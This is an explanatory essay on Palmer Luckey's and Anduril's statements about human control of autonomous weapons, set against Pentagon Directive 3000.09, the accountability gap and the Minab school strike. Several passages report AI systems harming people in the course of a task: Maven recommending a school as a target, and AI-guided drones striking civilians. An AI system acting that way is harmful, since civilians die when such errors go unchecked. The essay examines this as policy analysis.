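# Palmer Luckey on human control of lethal force and AI arms control

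## Palmer Luckey, his company and what he has said about human control

Palmer Luckey is an American entrepreneur who founded the weapons company Anduril Industries. He is a prominent defender of autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. He grew up in Long Beach, California, where his mother homeschooled him, and he left college to develop virtual-reality headsets. Facebook bought his first company, Oculus, for $2 billion in 2014, when he was 21, and later fired him. According to CBS News' *Tech billionaire Palmer Luckey wants to remake the U.S. military*, he blames the firing on his $9,000 donation to a group that supported Donald Trump in 2016, while Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, denies that politics was the reason. Luckey now also advises the government he sells to. According to Terrill (2026), *Anduril’s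 Palmer Luckey envisions missiles made in car factories, underground battles*, he leads Project Meridian, a 120-day Pentagon study of future war, with Elon Musk and Newt Gingrich.

Luckey co-founded Anduril in 2017. In an interview recorded by the Hoover Institution (2026), he called it a "defense product company", meaning that it develops weapons with its own money and sells them finished, whereas older contractors bill the government for development. By November 2026 the company was worth $90 billion, according to Technopolis News' *Palmer Luckey doesn't deny he's a doomsday prepper* (2026). Its Lattice software combines data from satellites, drones, radar and cameras and uses it to direct other machines. Roadrunner is a jet-powered interceptor that takes off to find and strike a hostile drone, and returns to land if it finds none. Fury, which the US Air Force designates FQ-44, is a fighter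 jet without a cockpit, built to fly alongside crewed fighters. Luckey says Anduril put $900 million of its own money into the project and flew the jet 556 days after signing the contract. The company also makes the Dive XL, a submarine the size of a school bus, and the Dive-LD, another underwater vehicle, which it won a Navy contract to build at a rate of 200 a year, according to Michigan Public's *He created Oculus headsets as a teenager* (2024).

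### Three grades of human control

Discussion of such machines focuses on how much a person still has to do before the weapon strikes. Three terms describe the levels of human involvement, and an interceptor drone guarding an airbase can illustrate all three.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement (each use of the weapon against a target) before it happens. The interceptor takes off, its sensors pick up an object, and its software classifies the object as a hostile drone. The interceptor then waits while an operator looks at the track on a screen and either authorises or refuses the strike. If the operator has stepped away, or the enemy is jamming the radio link, the interceptor returns with its warhead unused.

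With a human on the loop, the weapon acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The interceptor starts its attack as soon as the software has classified the target, and the operator has only the remaining seconds to call it off. If the operator does nothing, the strike goes ahead, whereas with a human in the loop it would not. The interceptor therefore already counts as an autonomous weapon in this setting, even though someone is supervising it.

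Under full autonomy, either nobody is supervising or nobody can intervene. An officer launches the interceptor to destroy any hostile drone inside a certain area during the next twenty minutes, and the software selects and attacks the targets. People still choose the area, the time limit and the type of target, and decide to launch, but no one looks at the particular object before the interceptor hits it.

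The aircraft can be identical in all three cases, because the grade of control depends on the software settings, the communications link and the orders. A manufacturer's description of its product is therefore not enough to tell which grade will apply in combat. A promise about human control has to specify what the human does and when.

### His statements on whether a person must decide

Luckey gave an unusually firm assurance about human control in August 2022, at a public talk in Sydney to recruit engineers for Anduril's Australian arm. The first audience question was about the risks of autonomous weapons. He replied that Anduril would always have a "human in the loop", and that its software was "not making any life or death decisions without a person who's directly responsible". The talk was probably on Thursday 18 August. Scott-Stevenson (2022), a research fellow at the University of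 Technology Sydney, wrote the following week that it took place on a Thursday, and an image file accompanying her article is dated 22 August. Ampel, the podcast company behind *In the Ops Room with Palmer Luckey* (2022), released a recording on 31 August.

Earlier the same evening he had described future wars with "billions of robots" acting together, far too many for people to pilot one by one. Scott-Stevenson thought this was in tension with the assurance. Strictly, the two are compatible, since a person can approve a strike without piloting the machine that carries it out. But with millions of machines, there would also be too many strikes for people to approve one by one. One commander could still be responsible for ten thousand drones that he sent out himself. If Luckey meant both remarks seriously, he was probably already using "human in the loop" to mean something looser than approval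 of every strike.

He was more guarded in an interview with Steven Levy for *Wired*, where he said he was against making it "impossible for these systems to ever be used in certain ways". Gizmodo Australia took this to mean that he would not rule out a weapon firing without a person at the controls. The remark concerns how weapons are designed, and a company can require approval for every present use of a weapon without building in a lock that prevents other uses. The Sydney assurance describes how Anduril intends people to use its weapons, but leaves open what the weapons can technically do.

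In a 2024 interview with Emily Chang of Bloomberg, Luckey said that if AI becomes central to how countries fight, it is "a certainty" that there will be "people who are killed by AI who should not have been ...". He said people had to "remain accountable for that". Gizmodo's *Palmer Luckey Says It’s a ‘Certainty’ That Future AI Will Kill* summarised this as a plea for keeping human beings in the loop. That goes further than the remarks it quotes, which are about who answers for a death afterwards. Luckey did not call in that passage for a rule that someone must approve a strike beforehand.

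Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, similarly shifted from human control to accountability in a July 2024 NPR report carried by the public radio station WFDD. The report described an Anduril drone with "a brain on it" that looks for targets, identifies them and flies into them. Schimpf said AI weapons were "not about taking humans out of the loop" but about making human decision-makers "more effective and more accountable to their decisions". He did not say whether the drone needs a person's approval before it strikes.

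The company had to be more explicit that October, after Luckey spoke at Pepperdine University in California and ridiculed the slogan that a robot should never decide who lives and dies. He used a comparison with land mines that he has often repeated. The technology site TechCrunch asked Anduril what he meant, and contrasted his remarks with what his co-founder Trae Stephens had told the journalist Kara Swisher in 2023. Stephens had said that Anduril's technology let humans make the right decisions, so that there was "an accountable, responsible party in the loop" whenever a decision could involve lethal force. Shannon Prior, an Anduril spokesperson, said Luckey did not mean that robots should be programmed to kill people on their own; he was worried about "bad people using bad AI". She also denied that he and Stephens disagreed. She said Stephens had meant only that someone is accountable,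 not that a human should always make the call. Slashdot's *Silicon Valley Is Debating If AI Weapons Should Be Allowed* reproduces the exchange in a long extract from TechCrunch's report.

This is the clearest statement of the company's position in the record, although TechCrunch paraphrased Prior on the decisive point rather than quoting her. Her two answers are hard to reconcile at first sight, because if robots should not kill on their own, it would seem that a human must make the decision. The third setting of the interceptor suggests how Anduril could hold both positions. The officer who launched it gave the order, so in one sense the machine did not act on its own, but nobody chose the object it struck. Other companies took different positions. Brandon Tseng, co-founder of the drone maker Shield AI, had told TechCrunch days before the Pepperdine talk that American weapons would never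 be fully autonomous, because "no one wants that".

When an interviewer raised the ethics of fully autonomous systems at his TED talk on 8 April 2025, Luckey said, "I love killer robots," according to Defence Connect's *No moral high ground in losing autonomous systems war, says Luckey*. In a longer interview broadcast on 18 May by the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, he said that all of Anduril's weapons have a "kill switch" that lets a human operator intervene if needed, according to CBS News.

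A kill switch belongs to the second grade of control, human on the loop, in which a person can stop a strike but no one has to approve it. Its usefulness depends on whether the person has time to use it and a working link to the weapon. Luckey told the same programme that he wanted one person to be able to command 100 aircraft. If each aircraft started one attack every ten minutes, that person would have a new attack to judge every six seconds. Luckey also said the Dive XL submarine could go on a mission lasting months "without communicating", listening for particular signatures and running, hiding or following according to what it heard. The mission he described did not involve an attack, but on an armed mission of the same kind, an operator could not send a stop command while the submarine was out of contact. The safeguard would have to consist of limits that people set before departure.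 Richard Stevens, a lawyer who writes on technology, wondered in Mind Matters' *Autonomous AI War Technology Delivers Killer Robots* what weak links might undermine the promise of a kill switch. He did not name any, but a lost or jammed connection is the obvious candidate.

By December 2025 Luckey was speaking openly of applying AI to "life and death decision-making". *Palmer Luckey makes ethical argument for using AI in War* (2025) reports that he said on *Fox News Sunday* that the area was "too morally fraught" not to use the best technology available. This claim is about accuracy and leaves open how work should be divided between operator and machine.

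In his Hoover Institution interview of 7 May 2026, the host, Peter Robinson, read Luckey a warning by Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, that nobody can tell what will happen when AI fighter planes on two sides meet. Luckey disagreed. He said engineers can build "formally verifiable software", which they can mathematically prove will meet a specification, and that he could make an AI-based system that "responds the exact same way every single time". He thought Kissinger had in mind large language models such as ChatGPT, which he called "radically different" from the AI that flies a fighter. As an example, he said a Chinese destroyer and a fishing boat differ in heat, outline, electromagnetic emissions and wake, and that he would bet his life on the software telling them apart.

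The safeguard here is the machine's predictability. Luckey's answer did not say that a person must approve each strike, or even mention the kill switch. Predictability matters for human control because an officer who knows how a weapon will respond can take responsibility for launching it in a way he could not with an erratic one. But it does not guarantee accuracy. A deterministic interceptor that mistakes a police helicopter for a hostile drone will make the same mistake whenever it receives the same sensor data. Luckey's example of a destroyer is also favourable to his case, because a destroyer is large and few things at sea resemble it.

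Luckey told the audience to take his word with "a pound of salt" because he was "the guy making billions of dollars" from selling arms. He referred them instead to the people who write the doctrine for these weapons, such as the Air Force's experimental operations unit, which was already flying the FQ-44. The advice is sound, but it leaves his customer, the armed forces, to decide under Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, whether a person has to authorise the aircraft's shots.

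### Two senses of "in the loop"

Throughout these four years, Luckey has maintained that a human being must answer for what the weapon does. He said "directly responsible" in Sydney and "accountable" to Bloomberg, and Stephens and Schimpf used nearly the same words. The safeguard he offers alongside this commitment has changed, from a human in the loop in 2022 to a kill switch in 2025 and predictable software in 2026. Each requires less of the operator at the moment of the strike than the one before. The change may reflect the different worries interviewers put to him rather than a planned retreat. For example, he spoke about predictability just after hearing Kissinger's comments on unpredictable machines.

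The harder problem is that "in the loop" can mean two things. In the usual sense, defined above, a person approves the particular strike before it happens. In the sense Prior gave to Stephens's remark, an identifiable person is responsible for the strike, whether or not that person knew of the target. Suppose the officer at the airbase launches the interceptor for its twenty minutes, and in the twelfth minute it destroys a light aircraft that has strayed off course. No human was in the loop in the usual sense, but the officer was in Prior's sense. Someone who takes Stephens's phrase in the usual sense will assume that somebody could have refused the shot, but on its spokesperson's account, Anduril undertakes only that somebody will be responsible for it.

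Luckey's words in Sydney fit either sense. "Human in the loop" suggests approval, but in explaining the phrase he mentioned only a person who is directly responsible. Prior was interpreting Stephens in 2024, not Luckey in 2022, so applying her interpretation to the Sydney talk is an inference. It is a fairly strong one, because the two men's wording agrees closely and she said they did not differ. On that reading, Luckey has never promised that a person will approve every strike.

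## Why he puts a person's responsibility above approval of every strike

People who ask for human control of a weapon may want a person to approve each engagement before it happens, to be able to stop the weapon once it has started, or to answer for having deployed it. It is easy to meet one of these requirements without meeting the others. An officer who lays a sea mine answers for laying it, but he does not approve the explosion and cannot prevent it. A drone operator may approve every strike on a list his superior drew up, yet the superior may be the one who should answer for the list.

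In the questions after his TED talk, *The AI Arsenal That Could Stop World War III* (2025), Luckey said the right way to judge AI weapons was problem by problem, asking "Are people taking responsibility for this use of force?" He has given four arguments against requiring more than that. All four count against a rule that a person must approve each strike, and the one about numbers and jamming also counts against requiring a stop control. None of them shows that anyone will answer for a wrongful death, so that has to be tested separately.

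### The land mine and the school bus

Luckey made his land mine comparison at Pepperdine in 2024 and again at TED, where he said there was "no moral high ground" in keeping AI out of mines when it could help them distinguish a school bus full of children from Russian armour. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anduril founder Palmer Lucky* credits a snappier version to the TED talk, but the transcript words it differently.

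The argument starts with ordinary mines, which explode without anyone deciding at that moment that they should. A mine that recognises vehicles would spare some of the civilians whom an ordinary mine kills. Anyone choosing between two weapons that both act alone should take the one that kills fewer civilians, so an army gains nothing morally by using mines that can't recognise vehicles.

The conclusion follows, but it is narrow. Nobody approves the explosion of an ordinary mine either, so the comparison cannot show that software is better than a person's approval. An army could also have a soldier watch the road and detonate the mine by wire, or it could lay no mine at all. (The treaty banning land mines covers only anti-personnel mines, so it does not settle the matter for a mine meant for tanks.)

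Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University who wants a ban on autonomous weapons, agrees with much of Luckey's argument here. In the Jacobin interview *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), he said that a modern anti-tank mine can already distinguish a tractor from an armoured vehicle, and that some count vehicles so that the whole column is inside the minefield before the first explosion. "It is hard to get too worried about that," he said. He finds it easier to see something wrong when people imagine a system like Anthropic's Claude choosing the targets. One reason may be that a mine stays where a soldier put it, and the soldier has already judged that tanks will probably use that road and school buses will not. A drone that searches a whole district takes over much more of that judgement.

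### Traps and the moment of violence

At TED, Luckey also argued that people have for thousands of years built tools that "divorce the design of the tool" from the decision to use violence, citing pit traps, spike traps and anti-ship mines. His modern examples were missiles that home in on air-defence radars, guns that protect ships from incoming missiles, and the Aegis combat system on American destroyers, which can fire on targets by itself.

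These examples justify autonomous weapons only if people were right to accept the older devices and AI changes nothing that matters morally. The history is more mixed than Luckey suggests. The 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines prohibited unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them. Its signatories accepted a weapon that explodes without a new human decision, but they were worried enough about this to limit how long it could remain dangerous.

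The claim that AI changes nothing is also doubtful. A man who digs a pit can fairly answer for the result, because he knows that anything heavy enough that walks over it will fall in. An officer who sends out a drone with learned image recognition knows what he told it to attack, but he may not know what else it will mistake for that target. Even if the software were as predictable as Luckey promises, the officer would have to guess how it would classify objects that no one had tested it on.

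Sparrow gave a good example in his interview of how much a person can decide in advance. The New York Times reported in August that a Russian drone guided by AI had killed three civilians in Ukraine. According to Sparrow, the Russians chose to attack gas cylinders, picked the service station and pointed the drone towards it, and the drone then recognised the propane tanks and flew at them. He was not sure it should be called fully autonomous. Luckey's comparison with traps works fairly well for a weapon like this, and it makes clear who is to blame.

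A human decision does not make such systems safe, either. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, which carried Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew, as O'Connor (2026) recalls in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

### Inferior technology and the number of strikes

Luckey went further on *Fox News Sunday* in December 2025. Thubron's *Palmer Luckey says AI should be allowed to decide who lives* quotes him as saying that anyone involved in killing must be "minimizing the amount of collateral damage". He added that there was "no moral high ground in using inferior technology", even if it allowed people to say they never let a robot decide who lives and who dies.

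Luckey argues that armies must kill as few of the wrong people as they can, and that AI will identify some targets better than people do. Where that is true, requiring a person to approve every strike would lead to more innocent deaths, so he concludes that armies should not bind themselves to such a rule. This is his best argument, because it compares the machine directly with the person. It also makes his case depend on evidence about which is more accurate, so it would support human approval wherever people were.

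Little of the public evidence favours the machines. According to Pentagon figures cited by Air Force Times, Maven, the US military's AI targeting system, correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Those figures date from 2024, so they are weak evidence about newer software. But Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven's introduction had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. An army could also have operators and software check each other for mistakes, such as those an operator makes when tired.

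Ray Ramos (2026) argues for this combination in *We Shot the Wrong People*, an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks AI that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he still opposes letting a machine make the decision. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and he thinks pattern-matching software cannot judge which.

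Ramos's own story fits his argument awkwardly, since a trained officer with several sources of information judged wrongly. Luckey could reasonably ask why human judgement deserves such trust. But Ramos limits his claim to close combat on the ground. He allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace. Most of the Anduril weapons described above operate in those settings, so he and Luckey disagree mainly about fighting in streets and villages.

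Even if the machine is more accurate, accuracy per strike is only one factor in the number of people wrongly killed, which Luckey says he wants to minimise. That number is the number of strikes, times the share that go wrong, times the deaths in each wrong strike. The following figures are invented and assume that every wrong strike kills two people.

| Weapon | Strikes a month | Share that go wrong | Wrong strikes | People wrongly killed |
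|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves each strike | 100 | 10% | 10 | 20 |
| Autonomous, same number of strikes | 100 | 4% | 4 | 8 |
| Autonomous, break-even point | 250 | 4% | 10 | 20 |
| Autonomous, ten times the strikes | 1,000 | 4% | 40 | 80 |

The autonomous weapon makes 40% as many mistakes per strike, so it wrongly kills more people if it strikes more than two and a half times as often. Luckey could reply that the extra strikes also hit real military targets and might end the war sooner, or that an enemy facing such weapons would not start a war. Either could be true, but he would then have to defend the larger number of strikes as well as the better sensor.

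The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 suggests that the number of strikes rises when software speeds up targeting. O'Connor reports that the two countries, with Maven's help, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. People still made the decisions, and nobody has published an error rate, so we can't tell from the war which row of the table applies, though it makes the row with an unchanged number of strikes look optimistic.

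### Too many robots to pilot

Luckey's argument from numbers is based on the "billions of robots" he predicted in Sydney, as Scott-Stevenson reported. At TED he added that large wars do not allow "a one-to-one ratio of people to systems", and that an enemy can defeat a remotely piloted weapon by jamming its radio link.

Luckey argues that machines must be able to act alone because future wars will involve very large numbers of them, no country has enough people to fly them all, and the links between people and machines will fail. The shortage of people is real. In his Hoover Institution interview, he said the US Navy needs about a thousand ships and could never find the crews for them. But he mostly expects lightly crewed ships, such as an aircraft carrier with 120 people aboard instead of 5,000, and those 120 people could still decide whether to fire. A lack of sailors is therefore a reason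 to automate painting, steering and repairs, but not firing, unless strikes come too fast for the crew to decide on each one.

Whether people can meaningfully review every strike depends more on the pace of the fighting than on the number of machines. If ten thousand drones patrol a coast and sixty find targets in an hour, a few officers could look at each target for several minutes. If six hundred find targets within the same minute, the officers can do little more than press a button to approve each strike.

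Jamming is the harder problem for Luckey's critics. Michigan Public reported in 2024 that Russian jamming had often made Ukraine's cheap civilian drones useless, and that Ukraine was looking for autonomous systems as a result. A designer can make a drone hold its fire or fly home when it loses contact, but then the enemy can stop an attack just by jamming the drone. A drone that gives up an attack on a supply truck can usually try again later, but an interceptor that holds its fire lets a missile through to the people it was defending. Jamming is therefore a stronger reason for autonomy in defence against fast weapons than in attacks that can wait.

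Once a weapon loses its link to its operator, the only human decision behind a strike is the decision to send the weapon. This helps explain why Luckey so strongly emphasizes the responsibility of the person who sent it.

### The accountability gap

Sparrow challenged this in a 2007 paper, *Killer Robots*. He argued that a war can be just only if someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths in it, and he considered who that could be. The programmers may have warned the army of the weapon's limits, and they cannot predict every choice of a machine that learns. The commanding officer gave the order, but if the machine really chooses its own targets, it seems unfair to blame him for a choice he could neither foresee nor control. The machine cannot be blamed, because punishment means nothing to it. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical because no one could fairly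 answer for what they did, a problem known as the accountability gap.

*Mind the Gap* (2015), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, framed the problem as a legal one. A commander who launches a weapon for a lawful purpose lacks the guilty state of mind that a war crime normally requires. Under command responsibility, a commander is also liable for crimes by his subordinates if he knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. But a machine cannot commit a crime or be punished. Victims could not easily sue either, because American law shields the armed forces and their contractors from most such claims.

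The best reply is that a commander answers for the weapons he chooses as well as for the soldiers he leads. Human Rights Watch has a point that command responsibility, in the strict legal sense, concerns subordinates, but nobody needs to treat a drone as one. A commander who fires a wildly inaccurate rocket into a city is responsible for where it lands. In 2007 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader, partly for ordering attacks on Zagreb with rockets too inaccurate to hit a particular military target there. Likewise, an officer who releases an autonomous weapon among civilians, knowing it cannot reliably tell them from soldiers, is responsible for the deaths that follow.

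The reply does not cover cases where a weapon passes its tests, is used under sensible orders and still kills the wrong people. The officer in such a case is neither malicious nor reckless, so a criminal court would probably acquit him. Courts already treat honest accidents with ordinary bombs this way, but autonomous weapons could make such cases much more common. To close this gap, Luckey would have to say what "responsible" means when no one has committed a crime, which he does not do in the interviews quoted here. It could mean that the officer loses his command or that the state pays the victims' families.

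Suppose a navy arms a submarine like Anduril's Dive XL and sends it out for two months, beyond radio contact, with orders to sink enemy warships in a certain strait. In the sixth week the two countries agree to a truce. The news can't reach the submarine, and on the seventh day of the truce it sinks a destroyer. Its sensors worked correctly and it followed its orders. Nobody could have approved or stopped that strike, so accountability is the only one of the three requirements that can still apply.

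The commander can be held responsible, provided it is for the right decision. He did not know that there would be a truce, but he knew that he could not recall the submarine for two months and that wars sometimes end in that time. He can answer for setting the period so long, just as the states at The Hague in 1907 expected navies to answer for drifting mines. An order that expired after a week unless the submarine surfaced to renew it would have made the submarine somewhat easier to detect, but it would have prevented most of the danger. Accountability after the event is therefore most useful when it makes commanders set tighter limits beforehand.

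### The school in Minab

In the Minab case, by contrast, people kept the decision. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, next to a Revolutionary Guard base. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to two US cruise missiles and counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts differ. By March, US military investigators had reached the preliminary view that the US was responsible and had used outdated targeting data, according to a New York Times report cited in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026).

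The missiles were not autonomous weapons in the sense at issue, and the software company Palantir, not Anduril, makes Maven. Maven gathers intelligence and recommends targets. Bloomberg described it as informing a human decision, according to EconoTimes's summary of the Bloomberg investigation. The retired general David Petraeus also said he believed a person made the final call, but the Pentagon has not confirmed this.

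Accounts differ on how much AI contributed to the strike. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former officers and people familiar with the campaign, who blamed the analysts who compiled the target list and missed a separate entrance and new walls visible in satellite images. The school was even in Iranian business listings. Albergotti thought AI would have been unlikely to make this error. But people involved in the internal review later told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the site as a Guard facility, that Maven recommended it as a target, and that some staff at US Central Command trusted the recommendations too much.

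These accounts are reasonably consistent. People let the record go out of date, and software that cut work on target lists from hours to minutes passed the mistake on faster. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated alerts built into the Pentagon's targeting platform to recheck old intelligence. Bloomberg found that specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, and linked their absence partly to staff cuts. Allam (2026) reported in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the administration had ended the Pentagon's programme for reducing such harm in 2025.

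Luckey could fairly cite Minab as proof that a person's approval is no guarantee. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window in which to review such targets, and approval in that time is not much of a check. But the same facts weaken the hope that better technology alone will reduce collateral damage, because the technology was available and the people using it were in too much of a hurry to heed the warnings.

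Holding a person responsible, the safeguard Luckey prefers, has not worked well so far either. According to Lawfare, a general outside the chain of command led the inquiry. Its findings reached Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. In July the Associated Press (2026) found that the administration had not directly accepted blame. As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not released the findings, and press coverage had not reported anyone being disciplined or charged. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. American officials respond that the United States does not deliberately target civilians, but Just Security points out that a reckless attack can also violate the laws of war.

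An official told CNN that the investigation took so long because the failures went back years and involved several layers. That may be an excuse, but the layers do make it hard to assign responsibility. One analyst failed to update a record, someone else dismissed an alert, officials cut the specialists and a commander accepted the list, and each of them can blame the others. After his mistake in Afghanistan, Ramos immediately told his commander that it was his decision and his responsibility, which he could say because he had personally given the order on the spot. When many people and a piece of software handle a target, an army would have to decide before the strike which person is responsible for it.

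## Pentagon Directive 3000.09 and who should set the limits

The US Defense Department has had a written policy since 2012 on what its people must check and decide before they use an autonomous weapon. The current version of Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, took effect on 25 January 2023. It binds the armed forces and the Pentagon's agencies but not the companies that supply them, so the Pentagon, as Anduril's customer, has to meet its conditions.

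### How the directive sorts weapons

The directive classifies a weapon by who selects its targets. A weapon system that selects its own is autonomous, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A particular flotilla of enemy ships is a specific target group, but a type of ship is not.

The imaginary submarine ordered to sink enemy warships in a strait is therefore autonomous, because it selects its own targets. If its commander had sent it after one particular flotilla, it could count as semi-autonomous, even though nobody could call it back in either case.

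The boundary can become unclear during a mission. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. The directive does not settle whether the swarm may then search the area for individual tanks to attack. If those attacks broke the laws of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible.

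A weapon's class also depends on how its owner uses it. Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", who can intervene but need not approve each strike. Just Security cites a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, according to which the operator in practice makes the final decision on each target. Armed forces that use the Altius this way are operating a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one.

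### Judgment rather than approval

Both kinds of weapon must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 government paper that calls it "a flexible term", because the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of one weapon. The judgment concerns how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require anyone to control it by hand.

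Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that it neither bans any type of autonomous weapon nor requires a human in the loop, though many people believe it does one or the other. He says the drafters left out the words "human in the loop" on purpose. One of his examples is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has defended Navy ships since 1980. A person normally controls it, but the operator can switch it to an automatic mode when too many missiles arrive at once. Another is a future air-to-air missile that looks for its own target after launch and that nobody can then overrule. In both cases a commander authorises the use of force and an operator activates the weapon, and Horowitz counts those decisions as the human judgment.

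The mistaken belief persists inside the Pentagon. In June 2026 an official claimed that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The 2023 text does not require one. The claim makes sense only if "in the loop" has the looser meaning Anduril's spokesperson gave it in 2024, that some identifiable person is responsible. Horowitz would prefer that officials drop the phrase and talk about human responsibility.

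Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and accountability problems of these weapons. The vagueness of "appropriate" gives some support to this criticism, because it is hard to show that an officer has broken a standard with no fixed content. But a fixed level of control would suit some weapons badly. Requiring a person to approve every shot would defeat the purpose of the Phalanx's automatic mode, while Horowitz expects that an autonomous tank would need extensive human oversight. How well a flexible standard works depends largely on who applies it and what they have to check.

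### Tests, reviews and exceptions

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon has to pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intends, and that it will otherwise break off or ask an operator for input. Operators need clear information about what the system is doing and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The directive calls for reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission.

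Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. In the first review, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must verify that the design allows appropriate human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. In the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, and the three officials must verify that tests have confirmed the design, that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it does not behave as intended, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

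Horowitz points out that research, prototypes and experiments don't need this approval. This suits a company like Anduril, which could have a nearly finished product before the three officials first consider it.

The directive exempts four groups of weapons from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks;
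- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and ships on operations;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The defensive weapons in the second and third groups may select objects as targets, but not people. Anduril's Roadrunner would probably be exempt if it guarded an airbase from drones while an operator supervised it. If an officer sent it out unsupervised, it would need the review. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes would also need the review, unless its autonomous use fell within one of the other exemptions.

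The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon must notify Congress of any waiver, tell the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, and report to them every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. The public learns much less, and DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* describes the department as largely unforthcoming about how it has applied the directive to specific weapons.

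### Luckey's position beside the text

Luckey does not appear to have publicly discussed the directive by name. He did not mention it in his Hoover Institution interview, even when he referred doubters to the people who write the doctrine for these weapons. His stated views can still be compared with its text.

| Point | Luckey | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each strike | Opposes it as a general rule | Does not require it |
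| Responsibility | A person must answer for the use of force | Those who authorise, direct or operate a weapon must take appropriate care and obey the law of war |
| Stopping the weapon | Says all Anduril weapons have a kill switch | Requires procedures for switching functions off but, on Horowitz's reading, permits a missile that nobody can overrule after launch |
| Predictability | Says software can respond identically every time | Requires tests in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts |
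| Time and area | Does not stress such limits in the interviews quoted here | Requires the weapon to keep to the commander's limits |
| Land mines | Uses them as his main comparison | Excludes them |

Luckey and the directive agree most closely on the point that critics find hardest to accept, that individual strikes don't need a person's approval. On predictability, the directive requires more than Luckey does. A drone that always attacks a certain heat signature is consistent, but an enemy who discovers this can lure it with a heater. That drone would fit Luckey's assurance but should fail the Pentagon's tests.

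The rule on time and area is weaker than it looks, because it requires the weapon to stay within the commander's limits but doesn't specify how tight those limits must be. The submarine that sank a destroyer during a truce was still within the two months its commander had chosen. The three officials could have insisted on a shorter period, but the directive doesn't require them to.

### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

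On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. DefenseScoop reports that the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), AI systems in the field must be robust, steerable and controllable, and preserve clear lines of accountability. The memorandum is also meant to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". These two aims conflict if officials come to see testing whether a weapon is controllable as a barrier.

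Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona and a Marine combat veteran, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth six questions on 12 June. Gallego (2026) asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire, what protected civilians in countries that host American forces, and whether the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to civilian harm. He also warned that an adversary could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing an ally's civilians so that the ally would close its bases or airspace to the United States. He requested answers by 26 June and had heard nothing when NOTUS spoke to him the following week.

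Horowitz told NOTUS he was less concerned, because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. But he thought Congress could usefully put into law that a human makes the decision to use force.

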